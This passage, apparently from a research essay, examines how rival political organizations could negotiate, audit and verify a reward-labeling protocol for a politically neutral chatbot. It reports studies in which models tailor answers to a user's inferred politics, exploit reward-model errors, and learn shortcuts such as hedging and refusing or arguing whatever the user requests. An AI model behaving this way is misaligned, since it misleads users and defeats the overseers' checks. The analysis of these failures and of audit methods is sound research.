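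The researchers tested this on 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that participants' views also converged more than in discussions without a mediator, and that the revised statements included criticisms from the minority. So a reward model could predict approval well enough to be useful, at least for people who had just explained what they thought. A chatbot's reward model would have to predict people's approval based only on which side they belong to.

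Critics object to the goal more than to the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and aggregation method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Negotiators could accept this criticism and still use the method, since they would be making those choices openly. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system's developers also suggest another kind of output, statements that set out where a group agrees and where it doesn't, which resemble what the Keystone participants wrote about nuclear power.

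Participants in the Habermas Machine's discussions could reject a statement they disliked, but nobody outside the conversation approves a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. Errors in predicted approval therefore matter more for a chatbot.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose something closer to a labeling protocol, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would rate a note. The developer would feed those simulated ratings into the Community Notes formula and use the resulting quality score, iₙ, to train a language model to write notes. They warn that a model trained only on this score would quickly settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest giving extra reward for novelty. Another danger is that the model learns to write persuasive, seemingly neutral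 notes that are wrong.

The results since then are promising but mostly indirect. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes work by De and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model on Community Notes data. People rated its notes significantly more helpful than human contributors' notes. This is the closest result to the proposal, although it used fine-tuning on existing data rather than reinforcement learning on predicted ratings.

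Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer on X for three months. They built it from prompts and search tools, without training it on ratings. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, and after adjusting for differences between raters and notes, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among left-leaning and neutral raters but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. If the rivals had agreed to use the average of left and right, a developer could report a clear improvement of about 0.05. If they had agreed to use the lowest side's approval, which was the right's, the developer could report almost no improvement.

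Publication rates are harder to interpret. In Li and Bakker's data, 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes were shown publicly, but the AI notes usually came later and so got fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), which covers 24 AI accounts over seven months, instead found that X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, more than double the rate for human notes. Among notes that went through a full review, R Street reports success rates of 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans.

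Approval doesn't guarantee that a note is accurate, though. The Columbia Journalism Review found many AI-written notes that were wrong or left out crucial context, and reported that quality varied a lot among AI writers.

### When labelers vote strategically

PARETO's participants signed up as individuals, but labelers under a negotiated protocol would come from organizations that had studied the formula before signing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that labelers become strategic once they understand how their labels are combined. Disclosing the formula therefore makes a protocol easier to exploit, even though it also makes the protocol trustworthy.

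Suppose seven of ten labelers on each side honestly approve a balanced answer about voter ID, while nine supporters of ID laws and four opponents honestly approve an answer that favors the laws. Under the lowest-side rule, the balanced answer wins by 0.7 to 0.4. But if four of the seven supporters who approve of the balanced answer vote no, its score falls to 0.3, and training pushes the model toward the answer their side likes better. The opponents can respond by rejecting that answer. If both organizations keep doing this, every answer ends up near 0 and the reward model has nothing to learn from.

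A plain average would be even easier to manipulate in this example. The honest averages are 0.70 and 0.65, so two dishonest votes would lower the balanced answer to 0.60. The lowest-side rule is worse in another respect, because it gives each organization a veto. If all ten supporters rejected an answer that all ten opponents approved, that answer would score 0.5 under the average and 0 under the lowest-side rule.

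Community Notes has the same problem on a larger scale. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that its contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with, and cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress targeted helpful notes. Some accounts could also fake agreement across party lines, causing the algorithm to estimate their viewpoints incorrectly and give their votes too much influence. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggests watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side. Such a fall is difficult to detect on X because the algorithm's estimate of a note's viewpoint can be inaccurate. It would be easier to detect under a protocol in which labelers belong to declared sides.

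The rivals could also compare each organization's labelers with a random sample of people who hold the same position. If 70% of ordinary supporters approve an answer, the chance that three or fewer of ten honest labelers would approve it is about 1%. One such result proves little among thousands of answers, but a pattern of them would be hard to explain by chance. An organization could reply that its labelers know the issue better than ordinary supporters, and it might be right. Using the random sample as the labelers would avoid this argument, but the organization could then say that the people in the sample never represented it.

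### The price of honest labels

Under a strategyproof method, no labeler can gain by misreporting. Such a method would make policing unnecessary, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can substantially reduce performance. The paper first proves that two existing training methods aren't strategyproof. One maximizes the labelers' total satisfaction, and the other maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off labeler, much like the lowest-side rule.

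The paper's example for total satisfaction involves two labelers and two answers, and can be restated in terms of voter ID. A supporter cares only about how much an answer covers fraud, and an opponent only about how much it covers access to voting. One answer contains half a unit of each, while the other contains three quarters of a unit on fraud and nothing on access. If both labelers are honest, the totals are 1 and 0.75, so the two-sided answer wins and each labeler gets 0.5. Now suppose the supporter pretends to dislike coverage of access as much as the opponent likes it. Their labels on access cancel, and the one-sided answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The supporter's actual satisfaction rises to 0.75, and the opponent's falls to 0.

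In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But any fully strategyproof method with k labelers may, in its own worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, however many labels they supply. The guarantee can therefore be no better than 5% for 20 labelers, or 50% if the protocol treats each side as a single labeler. This limit follows from a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Real disputes needn't be as bad as the worst case, so a strategyproof method could still produce a decent outcome on voter ID.

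Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. Suppose five labelers want an answer to give fraud a weight of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If the last labeler claims to want 100, the mean rises from 5.4 to 23.6 but the median stays at 5. Their method estimates each labeler's weights, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. A labeler can still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as each labeler supplies more labels.

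Taking the median would work well for labelers with a range of opinions and badly for two blocs. If eleven supporters want a weight of 9 and ten opponents want a weight of 1, the median is 9, the same as if the opponents had not taken part. The favorable results depend on the median being close to the mean, which polarization prevents. The guarantee also covers misreporting by a single labeler, but not by ten labelers following an organization's instructions.

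Wojtowicz and colleagues identify two fully strategyproof methods, assuming each person's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of its features. In the first, people vote separately on each pair of answers, and the count includes only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly. Exaggerating is then useless, but under majority voting the larger side would win every question on which the sides disagree. The second, called random dictatorship, picks one labeler at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, because a labeler's report matters only if that labeler is picked.

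PARETO's figures suggest that both sides would be less satisfied under random dictatorship than with a balanced answer. Suppose each side has an equal chance of being picked and always chooses the argument for its own position. Conservatives would then see an answer they rate at 0.74 half the time and one they rate at 0.47 the other half, for an average of about 0.61. Liberals would average about 0.62. Conservatives rate the balanced answer at 0.68 and liberals rate it at 0.69. Random dictatorship would make lying pointless, but each side's average rating would be about 0.07 lower, and users would get a one-sided answer every time. The rivals would probably do better to keep the lowest-side rule and check for dishonest labels.

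### False balance

Journalists use the term false balance for presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one. A formula that rewards approval from both sides could train a chatbot to do this routinely.

Few of PARETO's participants complained about false balance. They strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, and about 10% of the comments on those answers raised this objection, or roughly 0.4% of all readings. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." This is a disagreement about values, and a chatbot that took the participant's advice would be siding against the people who want vouchers. Stray defends balance in such cases by arguing that people deserve equal respect even when their opinions don't. That is a reasonable default for a chatbot meant for both sides, although it won't satisfy someone who thinks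 the other position is unacceptable.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) makes the best argument for using approval even for factual questions. Suppose one group tends to believe a false claim and another group doesn't. If only the believers like a correction, it probably doesn't correct anything, and if only the disbelievers like it, it won't persuade the believers. A correction that both groups approve is likely to be accurate and convincing. Stray and colleagues similarly expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which should push answers toward the truth.

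This works only if both sides would accept some accurate answer. Suppose nine of ten supporters of ID laws and three of ten opponents approve of an accurate summary of the turnout studies, while eight supporters and seven opponents approve of "Research on turnout is complicated." Under the lowest-side rule, the empty answer wins with a score of 0.7, against 0.3 for the accurate summary. The approach also fails if both sides believe the same false claim, since neither would object to it.

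PARETO can't settle the matter, because it left out factual questions. The plan in Stray's *Politically Neutral AI* (2025) included them, along with policy questions that mix facts and values. It also called for training a model to give answers of maximum equal approval, testing it on new questions, and checking whether its answers moved people toward better-supported views. PARETO did none of this and instead measured approval of existing answers. Its participants also rated single answers, so it doesn't show how people would feel about a long conversation.

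The draft protocol avoids the problem on purely factual questions by asking labelers whether an answer follows rule 5, not whether they approve of it. Policy answers need both kinds of label. An answer to "Should voters have to show ID?" might repeat the supporters' claim that ID laws make people more confident in elections, although research has found no consistent link. The rivals could multiply the two scores, so that an answer that misreports the evidence gets 0 no matter how many people like it. Suppose 80% of each side would approve the answer without a caveat about the research, but only 60% of supporters would approve it with one. If the reward were approval alone, the answer would score 0.8 without the caveat and 0.6 with it, so training would teach the model to drop the caveat. Multiplying by the factual score lowers the first score to 0 and leaves the second at 0.6.

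However, this fix makes the factual labels more valuable to both organizations. If one side persuaded the adjudicators to treat an opponent's argument as a factual claim, and then to rule that it misreported the evidence, that side could remove the argument from the chatbot's answers without winning any votes from the other side.

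## Whether the trained model follows the protocol, and how rivals could check

Even if both sides accept every label and the formula, the chatbot learns mostly from scores given to answers that no labeler has seen. The fourth premise is that the chatbot still gives the kind of answers the negotiators wanted to reward, and that outsiders can confirm this.

### How fair labels can produce a slanted chatbot

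Suppose every labeled answer that followed rule 5 sounded cautious, and every answer that broke it sounded confident. A reward model could match all the labels by rewarding caution. The problem might go unnoticed until a user asked about mail ballots and got a cautious answer that misreported the studies. When more than one pattern fits the labels, which one the reward model learns depends partly on the language model it was built from. That language model has usually already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and the reward model starts with its leanings.

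The trained chatbot's answers also depend on how it behaved before training. Even at the ideal end point of reinforcement learning, a gap in scores between two answers only multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving one rather than the other, so if the scores are equal, the odds don't change. Under the draft protocol, every factual answer that follows rule 5 scores 1. Suppose two such answers report the same ten studies, but one opens with the four that found a decrease in turnout and the other with the five that found no significant effect. If the chatbot gave the first answer three times as often as the second before training, it will still do so afterward, even if the labels and the reward model are perfect.

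Reinforcement learning also exploits the reward model's errors. Suppose a fair answer deserves a score of 0.6 and gets it, and 1,000 slanted answers each deserve 0.4. If the errors on the slanted answers are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring one will typically get about 0.72, and training will push the chatbot toward it. This happens even if the reward model is right on average, because training favors whichever answers score highest.

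### What reward models inherit

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used language models to classify the politics of each sampled document. In the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text, only about 5% of documents leaned clearly left or right. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In two datasets for the later training of one of the models, they were 4.5 and 6.3 times as common. The real imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in a test on news. On eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with those of the models. It would be surprising if the documents had no effect on the models' stances, but the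 correlation doesn't prove that they did.

These leanings can persist after training on the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical data and settings. They then had the reward models score every possible one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships. In an earlier test of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same data, the Llama-based model's top answers were versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model's were versions of "Love".

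More data narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons largely closed it. But reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after the same number of comparisons. Another pair of reward models had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method preserves more of the original language model.

These results show that two developers could follow the same protocol, use the same labels and get reward models with different values. They don't show a partisan lean, because freedom and love are not party positions. A protocol should still name the language model that training starts from. It would also need a lot of labels, because training on only a few thousand answers might let pretraining determine much of the result. With 20 labelers per answer, as in the draft protocol, 100,000 answers would require two million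 labels.

Existing reward models also favor some groups' opinions over others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys, converted their scores for the possible responses into percentages, and compared these with the responses of 60 demographic groups. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across models (average correlation 0.67, and 0.83 among political parties). The models' scores were closest to the responses of Southerners and people with less formal education, and relatively far from those of people with more extreme political ideologies and some religious groups. Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's views.

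The measure may explain part of this pattern. A reward model that scored every response about equally would look closest to a group whose members disagreed with one another, and furthest from a nearly unanimous group. Elle also collected most of the data in late 2024. Still, the result should worry negotiators, because these reward models poorly matched the opinions of people with strong ideologies, who are the most likely to run advocacy groups.

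### Agreeing to reward only the truth

Rivals who couldn't agree on any value question might settle for a protocol that rewards true answers and penalizes false ones. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this could still produce a political lean. The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, which covered science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to elicit false answers, and obvious facts about the world. They removed the small amount of political content they found, then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic.

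The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. The researchers suspected that false and right-leaning statements might share a style, such as using "not" more often. But a simple model that learned only short word sequences reproduced the lean on just one of the four datasets. Christian and colleagues attribute biases in reward models to pretraining. That seems the most likely explanation here too, although they didn't measure partisan lean.

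The lean doesn't show that the truth leans left, because many political statements express values, which scientific facts can't confirm or refute. The lean was strong on labor unions, but right-leaning statements did better on the death penalty and taxes. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote all the statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing.

A truth-only protocol provides no labels for value questions, but the reward model will still score the answers to them. The right could sign a protocol that covers only facts, agree with every label, and still get a chatbot that favors unions. The developer could avoid using the reward model on value questions, but then the chatbot would keep whatever lean it already had. So the rivals need labels for value questions too, even if the only rule they can agree on is that an answer must fairly include both sides. Fulay and colleagues'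 largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the size and direction of the lean could differ in current models.

### Balanced answers and partisan structure

A chatbot that gives balanced answers may still be able to give partisan ones. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behavioral norms. As each version completed 84 sentences, Tam measured a pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. The original model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the aligned model described the policy neutrally. The range of scores on the partisan pattern shrank from 1.75 to 0.40, but the pattern was still there. Earlier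 work had found that artificially amplifying it in the aligned model could produce partisan text.

Some of this structure is unavoidable, because a chatbot has to represent both sides' arguments in order to present them. The aligned model's neutrality was also fairly robust. When Tam amplified narrower features, such as one linked to attacks on President Biden, the aligned model stayed balanced while the original became partisan. Tam studied only one model, and its alignment training used no reinforcement learning, so a chatbot trained under a negotiated protocol might behave differently.

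Tam suspects that a model's guess about a user's politics could bring back partisan answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, provide good evidence that such guesses matter. They gave six models 500 multiple-choice survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70% to 77% of the questions. That figure fell to 14% to 43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican" and rose to 85% to 93% when it began "As a progressive Democrat".

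When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. The left lean in standard tests may therefore come partly from an assumption about who gives such tests. Multiple-choice questions also force a model to take a position, which a chatbot can usually avoid in conversation. A protocol has to specify whether an answer may change with the user's politics, and the rivals have to test whether it does.

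### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Training can also make a model's treatment of the two sides more equal. For *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote matching requests about 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They used two measures. For "sentiment consistency", a language model compares the two answers and looks for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as adding caveats to only one of them. For "helpfulness consistency", it judges how well each answer does what the user asked. (Despite its name, this is an average over all the answers, so a middling score could hide a large difference between the sides.)

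The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, they multiplied a helpfulness score by a reward that was highest for an answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample. For the other half, they rewarded helpfulness alone. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which they had not trained for, the model improved from 82% to 98%.

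They also found that using either reward alone taught the model a shortcut. A model rewarded only for balanced framing hedged and refused, while one rewarded only for helpfulness argued for whatever position the user requested, with no regard for symmetry. Rivals should expect this kind of exploitation, and multiplying the two scores seems to have prevented its most obvious forms.

The results depend heavily on the judgment of language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the sample answers and scored the training, and GPT-5.5 did the final evaluation. Using different judges is sensible, but both could have the same political bias. If the left-leaning samples were more extreme than the right-leaning ones, the midpoint would be left of center too. Rivals could write the samples for their own sides, but each would have a reason to exaggerate. On a scale where the honest samples are at −1 and +1, a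 side that moved its sample from +1 to +3 would move the midpoint from 0 to +1. Phan and colleagues tested only single answers on American and Western topics, so they could have missed a bias that develops over a long conversation.

### Published labels and secret questions

The easiest check is to publish the rules and all the labels, with the labelers' names removed. Anyone could then recalculate the scores and look for adjudicators who ignored a precedent. If each organization kept its own copy, the developer couldn't alter a label unnoticed. But publication proves only which labels the developer received. The developer could still add its own labels, or give the negotiated reward so little weight that it hardly affects the chatbot.

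Testing the finished chatbot addresses this problem more directly. Each organization could write questions in secret and have labelers from both sides judge the answers. If a chatbot breaks rule 5 in 1% of its answers, 300 randomly chosen questions have a 95% chance of exposing at least one violation. With 20 labelers per answer, that would take 6,000 labels, or $12,000 at $2 each. Questions written to provoke violations would expose them faster but wouldn't show how often ordinary users encounter them, so the best test would use both kinds.

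Törnberg and Schimmel's results complicate this. An organization that supports ID laws might reveal its position by how it words a question, get unusually agreeable answers, and miss a lean that other users see. It should therefore ask each question three times, as a supporter, as an opponent and with no stated identity, which would triple the cost. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests also comparing answers to questions that are similar except for what they imply about a political topic. For example, a chatbot might carefully report a set of medical studies with mixed results but carelessly report an equally mixed set of studies on turnout.

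The developer must not be able to adjust the chatbot after learning the test questions. It could lock the model by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that would no longer match if anyone changed them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. The developer locks the weights, an auditor picks the test material, and the developer proves how the locked model scored without showing the auditor the weights.

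For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of about 400 words, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. At that rate, proofs for 300 texts would take about 11 hours. The auditor could compare the model's results on two sets of texts, such as arguments for ID laws and arguments against them. But the standard score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text. A model could assign equal probability to both sets and still write slanted answers of its own, so labelers would have to read those answers anyway.

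The proof also doesn't show which data the developer used, or that users are talking to the locked model. The developer could prove separately, for each answer, that it came from the locked model. Such proofs used to be very slow. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a company's system that proves 53 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which is fast enough for a conversation. Each proof would also have to cover the developer's standing instructions, because they can change a chatbot's politics without changing its weights.

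### Training the reward model again

If an organization doubted the developer, it could train its own reward model on the published labels and compare the scores. Christian and colleagues, a university team, trained many reward models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, so a well-funded advocacy group could probably afford to train one. Repeating the chatbot's reinforcement learning would cost far more and require the developer's code and starting model.

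Matching scores would be strong evidence that the developer's reward model came from the agreed labels. A mismatch would be harder to interpret. If the developer had started from Llama and the other organization from Gemma, their scores could differ even if nobody had cheated. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the data. A developer could train 20 reward models and keep the one whose lean it liked best. That model's lean would typically be almost two standard deviations from the average. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for a developer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines these choices, so that others can verify it.

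Finnveden also imagines groups with different political affiliations training their own truth-seeking AI models and finding that the models tend to give the same answers. This would be impressive only if the models were independent, and separate training data doesn't guarantee that. Ceron and colleagues deliberately chose models whose training data didn't overlap, and the pretraining datasets still contained very similar stances on the eight policy issues. Two rival organizations could therefore start from different language models and get the same answer because both models reflect the same political lean in internet text. Agreement would be stronger evidence on questions about future events, because the organizations could later check the answers.

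### Proof of the training data

The rivals would also want to know that the developer used all the agreed labels and no others. Choi and colleagues found a partial test for whether a model was trained on a given example. Models temporarily fit the examples they have just trained on unusually well, so a verifier with a saved copy of the model can check whether it fits a particular example this way. An organization could use this to check that the developer hadn't dropped its side's labels.

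Showing that the developer used nothing else is harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that the developer save copies of the model throughout training and record the data used between them. A verifier then reruns the training from one copy to the next and rejects the record if the results differ too much. Rerunning everything takes about as much computation as the original training, while rerunning a sample takes less but could miss a manipulated stretch. A developer could also train on its own political data beforehand, so the record must begin with a starting model that both sides have accepted. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) warns that keeping records good enough to repeat a training run is difficult, especially for reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, which is the method the chatbot's developer would use.

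Cryptography can replace some of the rerunning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that a developer calculated each training update correctly from specified data. The proof covers a form of training that takes little computation and changes only a small add-on to a model. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof that a model learned from a dataset that an outside authority has certified. The two organizations could act as that authority by jointly signing the file of labels.

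According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of this low-compute training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Christian and colleagues used the same kind of training, and one of their reward models took about 9,600 steps. Proving them all would take roughly two to four weeks on one graphics processor. A newer system needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors, which would cut this to about two to three and a half days, though the steps may not be exactly comparable. A complete proof for a small reward model is therefore already feasible. None of the systems that Xia and colleagues list proves the reinforcement learning that follows, where the developer could still give the reward too little weight.

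Other methods are faster. Secure chips can attest to the program they ran, but the rivals would have to trust the manufacturer. Several parties could also run the same training and let a referee settle any difference. This works if at least one party is honest, and it suits rivals because they have a reason to catch each other cheating. But it multiplies the computation, and each party would need access to the data and the model.

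### Auditors from both sides

Most people will never check a proof or a training record themselves, so Finnveden wants as many people as possible to have a technically sophisticated institution they trust. He suggests that institutions with different political affiliations verify the same claims about one project.

In the voter ID example, each organization could appoint an auditor and bind it to secrecy. Both auditors would see the same labels, records and weights, and each would say whether it accepted a short list of claims, such as "The developer used every label" and "Users get the model we tested." An opponent of ID laws would need to trust only the opponents' auditor. That auditor might overlook a violation that helped its own side, but the supporters' auditor would have a strong reason to report it.

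This arrangement is weaker against violations that help neither side, such as a developer making its chatbot blander to avoid bad publicity. It also requires expertise on both sides. Finnveden recommends identifying the capabilities that groups such as opposition parties would need to verify the key claims, and encouraging those groups to develop them. If only one organization could afford a competent auditor, the other would have to accept its rival's word or the developer's.

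The chatbot could also be slanted even if auditors correctly confirm that the developer followed every rule, because the lean might come from pretraining. Auditors would therefore have to publish the results of the secret questions alongside their findings on the training, and the two organizations should decide before the freeze how large a lean would require the developer to retrain the chatbot.

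## Whether people outside the negotiation would accept the result

The fifth premise is that people who took no part in the negotiation will accept the chatbot's answers, including unwelcome ones. Even if both auditors confirmed that the developer had followed every rule, an opponent of voter ID laws who had never heard of either auditor could still dismiss the chatbot's answer about turnout. Nobody can test the premise directly until a negotiated chatbot exists, but psychologists and political scientists have long studied when people accept decisions that go against them.

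### Accepting a procedure and having good reason to

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes perceived legitimacy, which is whether people in fact accept a procedure's right to decide, from normative legitimacy, which is whether they have good reason to accept it. A procedure can have either without the other.

The 2020 US presidential election had a strong claim to normative legitimacy, but much of the losing side rejected the result. Both parties sent observers, Georgia counted its presidential ballots three times (once entirely by hand), and courts rejected nearly all of the more than 60 lawsuits. Yet in 2023, about two thirds of Republicans still told pollsters that Joe Biden hadn't won legitimately. Some of the more serious complaints concerned late changes to the rules. Pennsylvania's highest court extended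 the deadline for mail ballots less than two months before the election, although far too few ballots arrived in the extra days to change the result. This is a reason to freeze the rules early, since the losing side can cite a late change as grounds for rejecting the result.

Pan and colleagues' own experiment is an example of the opposite. They showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove or keep controversial posts, and said that an expert panel, a jury of users, a paid contractor or an algorithm had made each one. The researchers had actually picked the decisions at random, but participants still rated the expert panel as significantly more legitimate than the jury or the algorithm.

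A developer could exploit this by announcing that respected rivals had written its rules and taking the credit, while giving the negotiated reward almost no weight in training. In a review of research on fair procedures, MacCoun (2005) warns that preferring such procedures leaves people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". The audits therefore matter even if most users never hear of them.

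### Whether a fair procedure persuades the losers

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known defender of the view that fair procedures help people accept decisions they dislike. Tyler (1988) interviewed 652 citizens about their dealings with the police and courts, and found that the fairness of the procedure strongly influenced their satisfaction and their opinion of the authorities. But these were personal encounters, in which people could see, for example, whether a judge listened to them. People who read a chatbot's answer see nothing of the negotiation behind it.

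National institutions are a better comparison, but researchers disagreed about whether fair procedures lead people to accept their decisions. The political scientist James Gibson found no link between the perceived fairness of the Supreme Court's procedures and people's willingness to accept its decisions. Tyler and Rasinski (1991), in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy*, replied that the link is indirect, because fair procedures make the Court more legitimate, which makes people accept unpopular decisions. Gibson objected that survey data can't show which comes first, because people who already respect an institution may assume that its procedures are fair.

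Tyler (1994), in *Governing amid Diversity*, addressed this objection with two experiments on a total of 1,004 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Participants heard about an imaginary congressional committee considering federal aid for either hospitals that perform abortions or job training for Black workers. Tyler randomly varied whether the committee represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether it held open hearings or met in private, and what it recommended. Participants then said how fair they found the procedure and whether they would vote for a candidate who supported the recommendation.

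Balance and open hearings both mattered, and Tyler found no sign that they mattered less to people who disliked the recommendation. But the recommendation itself mattered more to whether people would vote for the candidate. Based on Tyler's published figures, agreement with the recommendation explained about 15% of the variation in willingness to vote for the candidate in the abortion experiment and 9% in the job training experiment, while balance and open hearings together explained about 3% and 4%. The two features explained much more of the variation in whether people called the procedure fair (16% and 12%, compared with 6% and 3% for the recommendation). Tyler concludes that fair procedures can maintain support among people who disagree, but warns against exaggerating their influence.

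Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) are more pessimistic in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. They ran 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly on high school students. In 18 of them, participants read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, each school class received about $290 in real money and had to either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. The researchers varied how the decision was made and recorded whether each participant had wanted the result.

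In one experiment, 312 adults learned that either a local referendum or expert administrators had decided on a ban. On a scale from 0 to 1, a referendum raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.285, and each one-point increase in perceived fairness was associated with a 0.378 increase in acceptance of the decision. The referendum's estimated effect on acceptance through perceived fairness was therefore 0.108, and a small direct effect in the opposite direction reduced its total effect to 0.097. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.397, about four times as much as the referendum did.

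Across 27 experiments, the median effect on acceptance was 0.04 for the procedure and 0.34 for the outcome, and the outcome had the larger effect every time. A final experiment on a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, about a local ban on begging, produced the same pattern. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got their way also considered the process fairer. Some perceived fairness is therefore just satisfaction with the result, so surveys that link perceived fairness to acceptance will overstate how much a better procedure can increase acceptance.

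One of the largest procedural effects came from interference with a vote, which resembles changing a protocol after it was frozen. Classes voted on what to do with the money, and in some of them the experimenters intervened for the losing option by making the students vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 higher where the experimenters left the first vote alone. If people punish a violated procedure more than they reward a sound one, two organizations that amended their protocol right after an embarrassing answer could lose more trust than they had gained by negotiating.

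Tyler and Esaiasson disagree mainly about what to expect given the data. Both find that a better procedure clearly improves judgments of fairness but has a smaller effect on what people will accept or support. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over time, even if they don't persuade people to accept a particular decision. This matters for a chatbot, because people may use it for years and get some answers they like. But it would be unwise to expect many opponents of voter ID laws to accept an unwelcome answer about turnout just because they had heard the rules were fair.

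Whether people accept a result may depend more on the losing side's leaders than on the procedure. Pan and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's decision in Bush v. Gore, which settled the 2000 election. Compliance was swift, and the Court's standing didn't measurably suffer. Al Gore conceded in 2000, while Donald Trump did not in 2020. The two elections differed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that acceptance of a protocol would depend heavily on whether the organizations that signed it would defend answers their own members hated.

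Explaining the decision may also help. In another study, Esaiasson found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, as long as citizens believed the politicians had paid attention, which the people who lost were reluctant to do.

### Expert panels and lay juries

Researchers on content moderation, the removal or labeling of social media posts, have compared the kinds of bodies that might write or apply a labeling protocol. Pan and colleagues measured legitimacy on a scale with a 20-point range, and the expert panel scored 1.7 points above the jury of users and 1.8 above the algorithm. Scores were about 7.4 points higher when participants strongly agreed with a decision than when they strongly disagreed. In their explanations, 42% of participants said in some form that groups were more trustworthy or impartial than individuals, but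 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views. Labelers chosen by advocacy groups would raise the same worry, because their job is to represent a side.

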